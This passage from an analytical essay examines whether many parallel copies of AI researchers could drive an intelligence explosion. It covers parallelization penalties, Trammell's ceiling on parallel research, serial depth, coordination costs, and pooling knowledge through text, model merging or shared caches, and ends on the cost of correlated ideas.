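Davidson and a co-author also defended the possibility of very rapid progress against philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. By default, the paper assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, a measure that combines chips with software efficiency. When the co-author asked for comments online, a critic objected that a second copy of an AI doesn't bring the different ideas, training and experience that a newly hired researcher does. The critic also pointed out that language models need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy.

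The co-author replied that accuracy was the wrong comparison, because copies of a researcher would work on many tasks at once instead of spending longer on a single one. The co-author also gave a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a top AI company that can either duplicate her n times or hire n more engineers. The duplicates bring nothing new at first, but engineers can retrain and think of new ideas, so duplicates could too. Hiring draws on a limited pool of talent, so each new hire is likely to be worse than the last.

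The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava might raise output roughly in proportion to their number, but argued that a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" with all her blind spots built in. The critic added that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement.

The co-author is right about accuracy. A model that gains little from thinking twice as long about one question may still gain a lot from answering two questions. The point about hiring is also sound. When a field expands quickly, its newer members may be less able on average, a loss that copying would remove. A study that only counts researchers will then find a lower λ than it would if they were equally able, and that λ would be too low for copies.

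But Ava's copies can all be excellent and still do the same work. The critic is concerned with how much their ideas overlap, which the thought experiment doesn't address because it concerns how good each additional researcher is. Retraining could reduce the overlap, but a company that wants a hundred kinds of expertise has to train a hundred versions of Ava, although it can then copy each version as often as it likes. Retraining would help most if her blind spots came from what she had studied, since retrained copies might keep any that came from how she reasons. The exchange gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns from copying, but we can't tell from it when they would set in, because the critic offers no measurement of how quickly the ideas would start to repeat.

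### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tried to estimate the effect of many fast copies by imagining the reverse. If a company with fewer and slower researchers would achieve much less, they argue, a company with more and faster ones should achieve much more. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
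|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Mostly typical technology workers, with some of the best | Level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has the same total computing power, 10 million chip-years. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which copies think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

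The comparison allows for losses from parallel work. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland say this is roughly equivalent to using λ = 0.7 for the smaller jump and λ = 0.3 for the larger one, because each jump then multiplies effective labour by about three. They also assume that AI researchers have overcome any lack of diversity that might keep them from finding the best ideas. This is a fair simplification for a thought experiment about speed, but it removes the problem that the critic of Ava's copies raised.

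One commenter objected that one reason SlowCorp would do badly doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and present-day AI development has no good way to use so many. A company that had always had few people and plenty of chips would have automated far more of its experiments. This is a serious problem for the argument because the tenfold estimate relies on an intuition about SlowCorp, which may come partly from imagining a company placed in an industry built for a different balance of people and chips.

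Another commenter doubted that so much work could proceed in parallel. The commenter suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing and combining their work might grow faster than the number of groups. The commenter thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Taken literally, and counting one insight per group, the example means that a thousand groups produce 20 times as much as one, as they would if λ were 0.43. But if those 20 insights were all the groups could find, another thousand groups would add nothing, whereas with a constant λ of 0.43 they would still add 35% more progress.

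In reply, a defender of the thought experiment pointed out that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Even with λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would have about the same effect as a fivefold increase in speed, and each worker would still think 50 times as fast. On these figures, the size of the workforce matters much less than its speed. A forecaster could therefore be quite wrong about duplication and still expect a large acceleration, provided that faster thinking speeds up research.

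The defender called 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering, but named none. Such studies would concern human programmers and would not be direct evidence about AI copies. The figure is also not especially harsh. The average in Sequeira and Neves's survey of human research was about 0.2, at which 50 times as many workers would make research only 2.2 times as fast, and Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.3 in their own comparison for the same increase in staff.

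Another commenter suggested replacing these competing intuitions with simple models of research as a tree of discoveries. Extra workers can explore other branches or find a way around a difficult step if the tree is wide, but most of them have to wait for the next discovery if it is deep and narrow.

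## The view that parallel research has a ceiling

When discoveries form a deep, narrow tree, only a few researchers can work on them at once, but the research equation doesn't limit how many can work in parallel. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the equation needs such a limit.

The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. Research offers no such guarantee. Two teams might write the same paper, and a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or copies do them at the same time, and put the results back together. (A ceiling of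 this kind would limit research but not production, so it would not stop robots from building more robots.)

A penalty such as λ = 0.5 allows for some duplication, but Trammell objects that in a model with any positive λ, a large enough team can still make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a factory that builds robots. However many of today's engineers join the effort with today's tools, productivity will not double in the next ten minutes. Somebody has to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

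According to the research equation, however, a large enough team could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose ten engineers would do it in a year, which contains 52,560 ten-minute periods. With λ = 0.5, doing it in ten minutes would take a team 52,560² times as large, or about 28 billion engineers. No human team will ever be that large, so the error of leaving out a ceiling hardly matters for human research. It could matter in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of copies grows with every improvement and the model is extrapolated to ever larger teams. The logarithmic alternative in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would require a far larger team still, but it has no ceiling either.

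### Parallelization technology

Trammell adds a second input to research, which he calls parallelization technology: whatever helps researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and recombine their work. In the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real line. For AI research, he points to Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at a time.

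Useful research effort, E, is then the smaller of two quantities:

E = min(R, P)

R is the raw effort, as before, and P is the most effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a project has 1,000 copies but can absorb the work of only 200, the other 800 add nothing until the technology improves. If it can absorb the work of 5,000, only more copies will help. In a real project, the value of an extra copy would probably fall gradually near the ceiling instead of dropping suddenly to zero.

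Trammell thinks that P has usually been larger than R, so that a shortage of researchers held back technology more than any difficulty in using them. This would help explain why economists could leave the ceiling out. Research fields usually grow over decades, which gives their members time to develop better ways of working together. A company that went from thousands of human researchers to millions of copies within a year would not have that time, and it could not use estimates of λ from human research to predict a ceiling that human researchers never reached.

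Some other growth models have a ceiling with a different cause. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a period when AI can do only a share α of research tasks and L human researchers have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity is at most 100 times what the humans could manage alone. At 99%, the limit is 10,000 times. This ceiling disappears when AI takes over the last task. Trammell's ceiling remains even then, because it depends on how the tasks fit together, regardless of who does them.

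### Three cases

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, raw effort is R = cA, so it doubles whenever efficiency A doubles. The outcome depends on whether the ceiling rises as fast. Trammell describes three cases in words, and a simple way to reproduce them is to set the ceiling at P = pA^κ, where p is a constant. Doubling efficiency then doubles the ceiling if κ = 1 and raises it by 41% if κ = 0.5.

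In Trammell's first case, parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, so κ is 1 or more. If κ is above 1, the ceiling eventually stops limiting research. If κ is exactly 1, the ceiling and the number of copies grow together, and a low ceiling reduces the growth rate by a constant factor but doesn't change whether the growth rate rises over time. Either way, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the usual result.

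If κ is below 1 and efficiency keeps growing, the copies will eventually outnumber the places for them, however high the ceiling was at the start. From then on E = pA^κ, and putting this in place of R in the research equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = δ p^λ A^(λκ−β)

In the second case, λκ is larger than β, and progress still accelerates, but more slowly than it would without a ceiling. In the third case, λκ equals β, and A grows exponentially. Automating research may then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep climbing. If κ is smaller still, growth slows down.

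The table shows the effect on the earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 0.8 and initial growth of 100% a year, assuming the copies are already at the ceiling when the period begins.

| κ | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 4 years | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.1 times | 3,125 times | Infinite after 5 years |
| 0.9 | 87% | 2.9 times | 165 times | Infinite after 10 years |
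| 0.8 | 74% | 2.7 times | 55 times | Steady at 100% a year |
| 0.7 | 62% | 2.6 times | 29 times | Slows to 50% a year after 10 years |

After one year, the four paths are so close that a company could hardly tell which one it was on. After four years, efficiency on the fastest path is about 100 times that on the slowest.

Trammell puts the lower limit of the second case at the point where parallelization technology improves just as fast as the technological frontier. The simple version uses A both for the frontier and for the efficiency of the copies, so its limit is κ = β/λ = 1/r, which depends on the returns to software research. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, the ceiling has to rise by more than 78% with each doubling of efficiency for progress to accelerate. With their highest value of 3.6, a rise of just over 21% is enough. A slowly rising ceiling is therefore most likely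 to prevent an explosion when r is a little above 1, as in their central estimate.

This also changes what forecasters can learn from history. They usually infer r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this ratio as a reasonable benchmark for the past, when growth was steady, but not for the future if self-improvement pushes AI off that steady path.

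Trammell argues that if a shortage of researchers was always the tighter limit, past growth rates can be used to estimate r but not κ. An r below 1 would still rule out a software intelligence explosion, because a ceiling can only reduce useful effort, but an r above 1 would not be enough to show that one would happen.

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the report, says the constraints could "delay, or even prevent" a singularity. Trammell himself is more cautious. He says they will not necessarily do either, and he expects that automated research will in all probability produce a technological explosion. He claims that forecasters are leaving out a number they need. He has no estimate of it, but suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time.

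### Serial depth

One reason for a ceiling in AI research is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some can't start until others have finished. An example is a project made up of tasks that each take one researcher a week. The first task is to measure where the current training method wastes computing power. Three tasks depend on that result, each a test of one possible fix. When all three are done, a researcher combines the fixes that worked. Next come three trial runs of the combination with different settings, then one large training run that depends on their results, and finally an evaluation of the finished model.

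The diagram has ten boxes, so one researcher needs ten weeks. Its longest path passes through six boxes, so no team can finish in less than six weeks. Three researchers can finish in six, and a fourth would have nothing to do. Computer scientists call the total the work and the longest path the span. *Parallelism*, a glossary entry for the parallel programming tool OpenCilk, defines parallelism as the ratio of work to span, which is the largest speed-up possible with an infinite number of processors. Here it is 10/6, or about 1.7.

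A larger team could test a hundred fixes instead of three, and then a hundred settings. The diagram would have 204 boxes, but there would be work for a hundred researchers in only two of the six weeks. The extra researchers would probably improve the result, but the project would still take six weeks, and each further test would be less likely to beat the best one so far.

Copies could also shorten the chain by preparing for every outcome. If each of the twenty week-long experiments in the chain has only two possible results, and the copies can design every follow-up in advance, they could cover every possible sequence by running about a million experiments at once, and finish in a week. Two million experiments would cover only one more step, so the pace grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, as in the alternative to a constant λ. If each experiment had ten possible results, covering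 all twenty steps would take more than ten billion billion experiments.

Trammell uses an extreme version of this to answer the suggestion that a company with enough chips could try everything at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. A structure that stored all these models with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

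More computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. Copies that think faster shorten only the thinking. If half of each week in the diagram is spent thinking and half waiting for computers, copies that think 50 times as fast would cut the six weeks to just over three, and even infinitely fast thinking could not cut them below three. Some thinking also has to be done in sequence. Language models do better on hard problems when they reason in more successive steps, and a thousand copies that each take one step can't always replace one copy that takes a thousand.

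Long training runs may be the hardest steps to shorten. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists them among the possible limits on an explosion, but concludes that the feedback loop could still radically speed up AI progress. It adds that long runs could limit the rate of progress even if the gap in ability between successive generations kept growing. A fixed delay therefore doesn't rule out all acceleration, because each run might produce a larger advance than the one before.

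Companies can leave long runs out of the chain only if shorter runs are informative. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a quick, small test wouldn't show the value of such an idea, the chain still has to include a slow, large test.

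The point about order predates the debate over copies. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asked how people could tell when artificial general intelligence was close enough for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project to succeed. It argued that a project can use very large resources efficiently when it has several approaches to try in parallel, but that money does less to speed up a project whose problems must be solved one after another. If one of those problems needs lengthy training in the physical world, it limits the speed of the whole project. In Trammell's model, these limits can move as tools improve, so he treats the ceiling as growing rather than as a fixed minimum time.

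Nobody knows how much serial depth AI research has, meaning how much of it has to be done in sequence. According to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile page, Philip Trammell is working on this among other questions. He is asking how far the need for serial experiments holds research back, compared with inputs that could expand quickly once AI did the work. The research paper behind his report suggests looking at past improvements to a small language model. Different researchers could have made the improvements that work independently at the same time, while those that work only in combination probably had to come in order.

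### Coordination and the one-time jump

A million copies also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine their work. Suppose each copy writes one short report a day, and a report takes a minute to read. A copy that only read could finish 1,440 reports a day, or 0.14% of the total. Faster thinking wouldn't help, because the copies would also write faster. Somebody or something has to choose which reports each copy reads, and a million copies are worth having only if those choices are good.

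Trammell largely agrees with the one-mind view about how easily copies can start work and share results. He therefore thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But he points out that the ceiling would still be finite, and that raising it further is itself a research problem with its own limits on parallel work.

This concession could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose that, in the simple version of the model, the ceiling starts m times as high as the number of copies. With κ below 1, the copies reach it only when efficiency has grown by a factor of m^(1/(1−κ)). If m is 10 and κ is 0.8, that factor is 100,000. In the example from the table, where progress without a ceiling would become infinite after five years, the copies would take four and a half years to reach the ceiling. By then, software might have run into limits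 of its own. With κ at 0.5, the copies would reach the ceiling after efficiency had grown a hundredfold, which would take about three years. A ceiling can therefore determine the long-run outcome without affecting the part of a takeoff that most forecasts cover.

However, the head start exists only if coordination is the tighter limit. Identical weights do not shorten a training run. If the need to run experiments in order already limits how many researchers a project can use, replacing people with copies that cooperate perfectly would raise the ceiling very little.

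### Better communication or better researchers

One online commenter, replying to Trammell, argues that direct exchange of internal states, as in *AI 2027*, would probably solve the coordination problem. Copies that could share complex thoughts almost instantly and keep learning as they worked would have little trouble avoiding redundant plans. Serial depth would then be the main remaining limit. The commenter does not expect such systems in the near term.

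It is less clear that such an exchange would solve the problem of choosing what to read, because each copy, like Patel's central model, would still have to process whatever it received. Even a complete solution would remove only one of the two bottlenecks.

A more promising way to get past the ceiling is to make each copy better at research. Trammell himself says that AI systems could improve much faster than people in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Better taste directly reduces serial depth. If twelve of the twenty successive experiments lead nowhere and a better researcher skips them, the project takes eight weeks instead of twenty. In the example from the table, the ceiling has to rise by 74% with each doubling of efficiency to keep growth steady. The required rise falls to 58% if each doubling also makes every copy 10% more productive, and to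 zero if it makes every copy 74% more productive.

Trammell names two other advantages of AI researchers that do not depend on how many there are. They would presumably not leave to start competing companies, which would help technology a great deal according to some growth models. Developers might also learn to build teams of AI models whose thinking varies more than people's does. However, he regards the models' present similarity as a severe limitation, and thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

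In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that more agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He suggests that how well agents can divide the work may depend on the structure of machine learning problems. If so, better coordination tools would raise the ceiling by only a limited amount. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, was unsure how much this matters while the underlying models keep improving at an impressive rate, with or without large teams of agents.

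Smith's doubt is reasonable. It favours the quality reading over the speed reading because it relies on each model being more capable than the last. But improving models also takes research. If that research has reached its ceiling, models will improve more slowly too, unless each improvement makes the copies so much better at finding the next one that a company no longer needs more copies.

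## Whether copies can pool what they learn

After a day's work, one copy of an AI researcher may have learned that a setting makes training unstable, and another that a data set is full of errors. They can pool these lessons by writing them down, by changing the weights they share, or by passing on the numbers a model computes as it works. The one-mind view holds only if at least one of these channels works for thousands or millions of copies.

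### Why identical copies still have to communicate

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set conflicts of interest aside to see which problems of organisation remain. A team, in their sense, is a group whose members all want the same thing but see different parts of the situation. Member i observes some information, y_i, and chooses an action by a rule, a_i = α_i(y_i). The best set of rules maximises the expected value of a common payoff

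u(a_1, …, a_n, x)

where x is the true state of the world. Members who reason identically can all work out the same best rules in advance, but each rule can still use only what its own member observes.

For example, suppose two copies each independently have an even chance of finding a promising result on any given day, and the company has enough chips for one large training run. A run succeeds if it is based on a promising result and fails otherwise, but if both copies start a run, both runs crash. If each copy starts a run whenever its own result is promising, the team succeeds only when exactly one result is promising, which is half the time. Reserving the chips for one copy also succeeds half the time, and no other pair of rules does better without communication. If the copies can compare results first, they succeed whenever at least one result is promising, which is three quarters of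 the time.

The difference of a quarter is the value of communicating, so communicating is a net gain only if it uses up less than that. In this case a one-word message is enough, and the second copy doesn't need to read the first copy's logs. Communicating is harder in research because nobody knows in advance which detail another copy will need.

### Text

In every deployed system where agents communicate, they exchange information only through natural language, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). Developers rarely update the weights of an agent in use, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). A deployed research agent therefore learns from other copies by reading their notes, code and logs, although an AI company could be trying other methods internally.

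Written notes do help. *Learning on the Job* describes a program that turns the feedback on each task into a short written lesson, stores it, and retrieves it when it seems relevant to a later task. With corrections as feedback, the stronger of two models completed 39.7% of its tasks, up from 24.8%, with no change to its weights. Any number of copies could use the same store, but they might trust it too much. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with stored experience repeat less exploration but sometimes skip checks that the current task needs. If copies share a store, one note that overstates its lesson could lead many of them to skip the same check.

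The main limit is how much a copy can read. Suppose 1,000 copies each write a 2,000-word report every day. To keep up, each copy would have to read two million words a day, or about 2.6 million tokens. A million-token context would hold less than two fifths of that. Reading one day's reports would take more than three and a half days at 380 words a minute, the pace Steinhardt assumed for human thought.

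Models read much faster than they write, because they can process all the words of a finished text at once. But even if reading a word takes only a fifth as much compute as writing one, reading two million words takes as much compute as writing 400,000, which is 73% of what a copy writes in 24 hours at 380 words a minute. With about 1,400 copies, the reading would take as much compute as all their other work.

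Summaries shorten the reading. One copy could condense each group's ten reports into 2,000 words, and another could condense each division's ten group summaries to the same length. Each copy would then read the ten reports from its own group, ten group summaries from its own division and ten division summaries, or 60,000 words. With ten times as many copies, each would have only another 20,000 words to read. But a division summary covers a hundred reports, so it has 20 words for each. A copy elsewhere might learn that somebody had tried a new training method, but not which setting made it fail. It could search the full reports for the missing detail, but only if it suspected that something had been left out.

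### The dispute over combining updates

Copies would not have to read each other's reports if the lessons were already in their weights. Large training runs already pool learning in this way, by averaging gradient updates as Steinhardt imagines for deployed copies. In data-parallel training, N replicas with the same weights θ each process a different batch of examples, and all of them apply the average of their gradients, g_1 to g_N:

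θ_new = θ − η (g_1 + … + g_N) / N

The constant η sets the size of the step. Because the replicas have identical weights at the start of every step, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all N batches. But the replicas must communicate constantly. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports 1,767 terabytes of communication for an ordinary data-parallel run on 100 billion tokens.

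It is less obvious what happens when copies spend days on different jobs before anyone combines their updates. People argued about this after devrandom posted *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* on the forum LessWrong in April 2024. Devrandom expected copies of a human-level AI to collaborate better than people, partly because a developer could apply any fine-tune (a round of further training on new material) to all of them.

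One commenter replied that this works only if fine-tunes can be combined, and doubted that they can. Tuning a model for one task slightly worsens it at others, so nobody could merge a million separately tuned models into one of the same size that did all million tasks equally well. The commenter, who had sometimes been baffled in the morning by their own code from the night before, also doubted that copies would always understand one another's text.

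A second commenter answered that a fine-tune is only a gradient step on a batch of data, and that developers already combine such steps from thousands of processors. The processors don't need to be perfectly synchronized, since training still works when some updates come from slightly outdated weights. The commenter thought the only open question was how much efficiency is lost.

The first commenter was using "task" in a different sense. They argued that a model trained only on DNA sequences should predict them better than an equally large model trained on both DNA and computer code, so a company would want specialists, which would no longer have identical weights. The second commenter doubted that specialising would help much, and pointed out that the copies within each speciality could still share updates.

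These two commenters were largely defending different claims, and later research partly supports both. The second is right about copies that synchronise often. In a method called DiLoCo, each replica trains alone for H steps, then the system averages the replicas' weight changes and uses the result to update a shared model, which cuts communication by a factor of H. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), models trained this way predict text as well as ordinarily trained ones, with up to eight replicas and hundreds of steps between exchanges, though researchers have rarely tested such models on practical tasks. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets replicas train out of step, which would suit copies that finish their work at different times.

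But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that when replicas wait longer to synchronise (a larger H), they drift further apart, and their average change is less closely aligned with the direction that close synchronisation would have taken. These replicas also all had the same task, predicting text, while copies in a research organisation would have many different ones.

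### Merging specialists

Research on model merging tests the first commenter's claim more directly. Developers fine-tune several experts from one base model, θ_0, and then add their average change to the base:

θ_merged = θ_0 + (c/k)(v_1 + … + v_k)

Here v_i is the change in weights that made expert i, k is the number of experts and c is a constant, often 1. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, examined 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The experts came from nine fields, including algebra, physics and programming. The merged model's average prediction error, L, closely followed

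L = L_∞ + A/(k + b)

where L_∞ is a floor that the error approaches as the number of experts grows, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. Six of the nine experts were enough for 90% of the improvement. Merging came close to the results of training one model on all the fields together, for almost no computing time, and larger models were easier to merge.

The same formula implies that a very large number of experts would add little. If b is zero, going from one expert to nine lowers the error by 8A/9, and going from nine to infinitely many lowers it by only another A/9. Even a million similar experts would therefore add at most an eighth of what the first nine achieved. (Wang and colleagues merged at most nine in these tests, and 16 in an extension, so this is an extrapolation.)

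Averaging also weakens rare lessons. The floor depends on the experts' average change, so a lesson that most of them learned survives the merge. If only one copy in a thousand learned it, it enters the merged model at a thousandth of its original strength. This is a serious problem for research, where the most valuable lesson may be one that only a single copy learned. Wang and colleagues also tried three merging methods more elaborate than averaging, but the differences between methods shrank to about 2% with eight experts.

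Other experiments show similar limits. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025), performance peaked before all ten available experts had been merged. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares language experts trained for 256 and 2,048 steps. The longer training raised the experts' average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4%. This supports Hanson's worry that copies adapted to different tasks may be hard to combine.

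A company can still merge a few experts successfully. *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-weight commercial language model that Cohere built this way. The merged model scored only 1.8% below the experts on average, though the largest drop was in programming, which matters a great deal for AI research. Merging therefore looks useful for combining a handful of specialities, but there is no evidence that it could combine what a million copies have learned separately.

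### Training one model on every copy's experience

The second commenter proposes continually training one central model instead of merging a million models. When a copy comes across something new or difficult in its ordinary work, it sends a few kilobytes of text to a central group of a few thousand chips. Those chips train the model on this text and send the changed weights back out, so no copy is more than a few hours out of date. Another commenter thought hourly updates might be enough, because most experience isn't worth storing in weights. For example, a copy that has searched part of a problem without success can report that in a few words.

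This is a practical version of the merging that Patel imagines for his central model, and the computation it takes need not grow faster than the number of copies. Suppose each copy produces 500 tokens a minute, or 30,000 an hour, and sends in 1,000 tokens of messages an hour. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so a single pass over an hour's messages would take as much as producing 3,000 tokens, or 10% of what the copy uses to write. That share doesn't grow with the number of copies, so the training lowers δ but not λ.

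One training pass over each message may not be enough. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a small system that stores agents' experience and trains on it while they continue to work. Reusing the stored experience was critical for learning from few examples. If each message needed ten passes, training would take as much compute as generating everything the copies produced. More encouragingly, on the one adversarial task they tested, updating the weights helped more with later tasks than keeping the experience in context, and caused less forgetting.

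Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned first (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026). *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines the simplest case, learning separate facts one at a time. Models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and they forget more when an update moves their weights further. Even after a model stopped giving the right answer, its weights sometimes still made that answer more likely than it was before training, so the fact was not always completely lost.

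Developers can also pool the copies' experience when they train the next version of a model. In distillation, they train one model to reproduce the outputs of others. A company could let thousands of copies work for several months, keep their best solutions, and train the next version on them. Every new copy would then start with skills that the old copies had acquired separately. But this process is far slower than an hourly update, and the solutions don't necessarily show how the copies found them.

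*Learning on the Job* lists a new round of evaluation and safety testing among the drawbacks of every weight update. A company that updated its model every hour would have to test it 24 times a day or let copies work with untested weights.

### Passing on internal states

The third channel carries what a model has computed but not written down. As a model reads, its activations pass from each layer of its network to the next. The model also builds up a key-value cache, which serves as its working memory of the text so far. For every token, each layer stores a key, which the model uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. When the model produces its next token, each layer compares a query, q, with all the keys, K, and takes a weighted average of the values, V:

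softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each key, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. If one copy gives its cache to another with the same model weights, the second can continue as if it had read the text itself.

A cache holds far more data than the text it came from. The small model that Deng and colleagues used has 28 layers, and each stores 256 numbers for a token's keys and 256 for its values. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 2,000-word report takes up about 75 megabytes, compared with about 12 kilobytes for the report itself. But an identical copy could compute the same cache from the text, so sending it saves computation without adding information. Sending the cache can add information only if the sender also does some reasoning that it doesn't write out.

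*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, LatentMAS, that does this. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. The first three reason in activations instead of words and pass on their caches, and only the solver writes an answer. In theory, an 8-billion-weight model would need about 377 tokens of text to express all that one such reasoning step can hold. Across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the single models and text-based teams it was compared with. It also produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast as the text-based teams.

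Other experiments found similar advantages over text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li passed activations from one model to another. This method performed up to 27% better than text and used less than a quarter of the computation. The caches in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) beat both text and an earlier method, Cache-to-Cache, in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs. In *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), Rossi, Raghunath and Wu tested agents with different contexts, as copies at work would have. In early experiments, their method ran 8.5 times as fast as text and gave 23% more exactly correct answers.

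A higher score doesn't prove that one agent learned anything from another, though. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiving agent a cache from the wrong problem. On standard mathematics and science tests, which the receiver could solve alone, the swap changed LatentMAS's accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points in all three sizes of the main model. That is no more than the system's average reported advantage over text. On medical exam questions, the receiver evidently needed some cache, but which question it came from hardly mattered. An empty cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4.

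The result was very different when the sender had facts that the receiver needed and couldn't work out. One model answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23% to 25% with a cache of irrelevant facts. It also scored 100% when the facts were put into its prompt as plain text. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on two other published systems. One carried about a tenth as much useful information as LatentMAS, and they detected none in the other.

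Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found both effects. Messages in LatentMAS raised a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points, and by 8.3 points when the message came from a different problem. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, studied what is lost when a model puts its internal state into words. Putting the state into text lost 88% of the features that Wenzel could identify, yet agents that exchanged internal states did no better than agents that exchanged text. The lost features seemed to concern mostly wording rather than meaning.

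So far, sharing internal states seems to help models communicate faster, but not to convey much more information. The tests used small models and fairly simple tasks, and most added the channel to a model that was already trained. Models designed to share memory this way, like the fictional ones in *AI 2027*, might benefit more.

Pooling caches also gets harder as the group grows. Deng and colleagues gave a model a passage with one fact missing, along with caches from several copies, only one of which had read the full passage. A small trained add-on helped the model find the right cache. With one cache, accuracy was 64 points higher than in control tests. The gain fell to 31 points with four caches and 16.5 with eight. Copies that share written reports face the same problem of finding the useful message among many.

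Specialising copies makes it harder for them to pool what they learn. With four caches to choose from, the add-on worked just as well when the senders were a version of the model tuned to follow instructions. But it gave no detectable benefit when they were versions tuned for programming or mathematics, even though all the models shared a design and came from the same family. A company that tunes some copies for programming and others for mathematics may get better researchers, but those copies might be able to communicate only in words.

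## Whether identical copies have the same ideas

Tuning copies for different jobs makes it harder for them to share what they learn, but identical copies may all propose the same experiment. On the redundancy reading they always do, so a thousand copies are worth no more than one. Real copies come closer to this extreme the more strongly their ideas and errors are correlated.

### What correlation costs

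Suppose N copies each estimate how much a new training method would help, and a company averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all copies make the same error. The average then has an error with variance

σ² (1 + (N−1)ρ) / N

With n independent copies, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows that the N copies are worth

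N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 100 copies are worth about 9, and no number of copies is worth more than 10. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies, but it leaves the ones they share.

A company looking for one good idea is in a different position, because it can keep the best proposal and ignore the rest. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is now the correlation between two copies' ideas for the same problem. The quality of copy i's idea then has two parts:

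q_i = √ρ s + √(1−ρ) e_i

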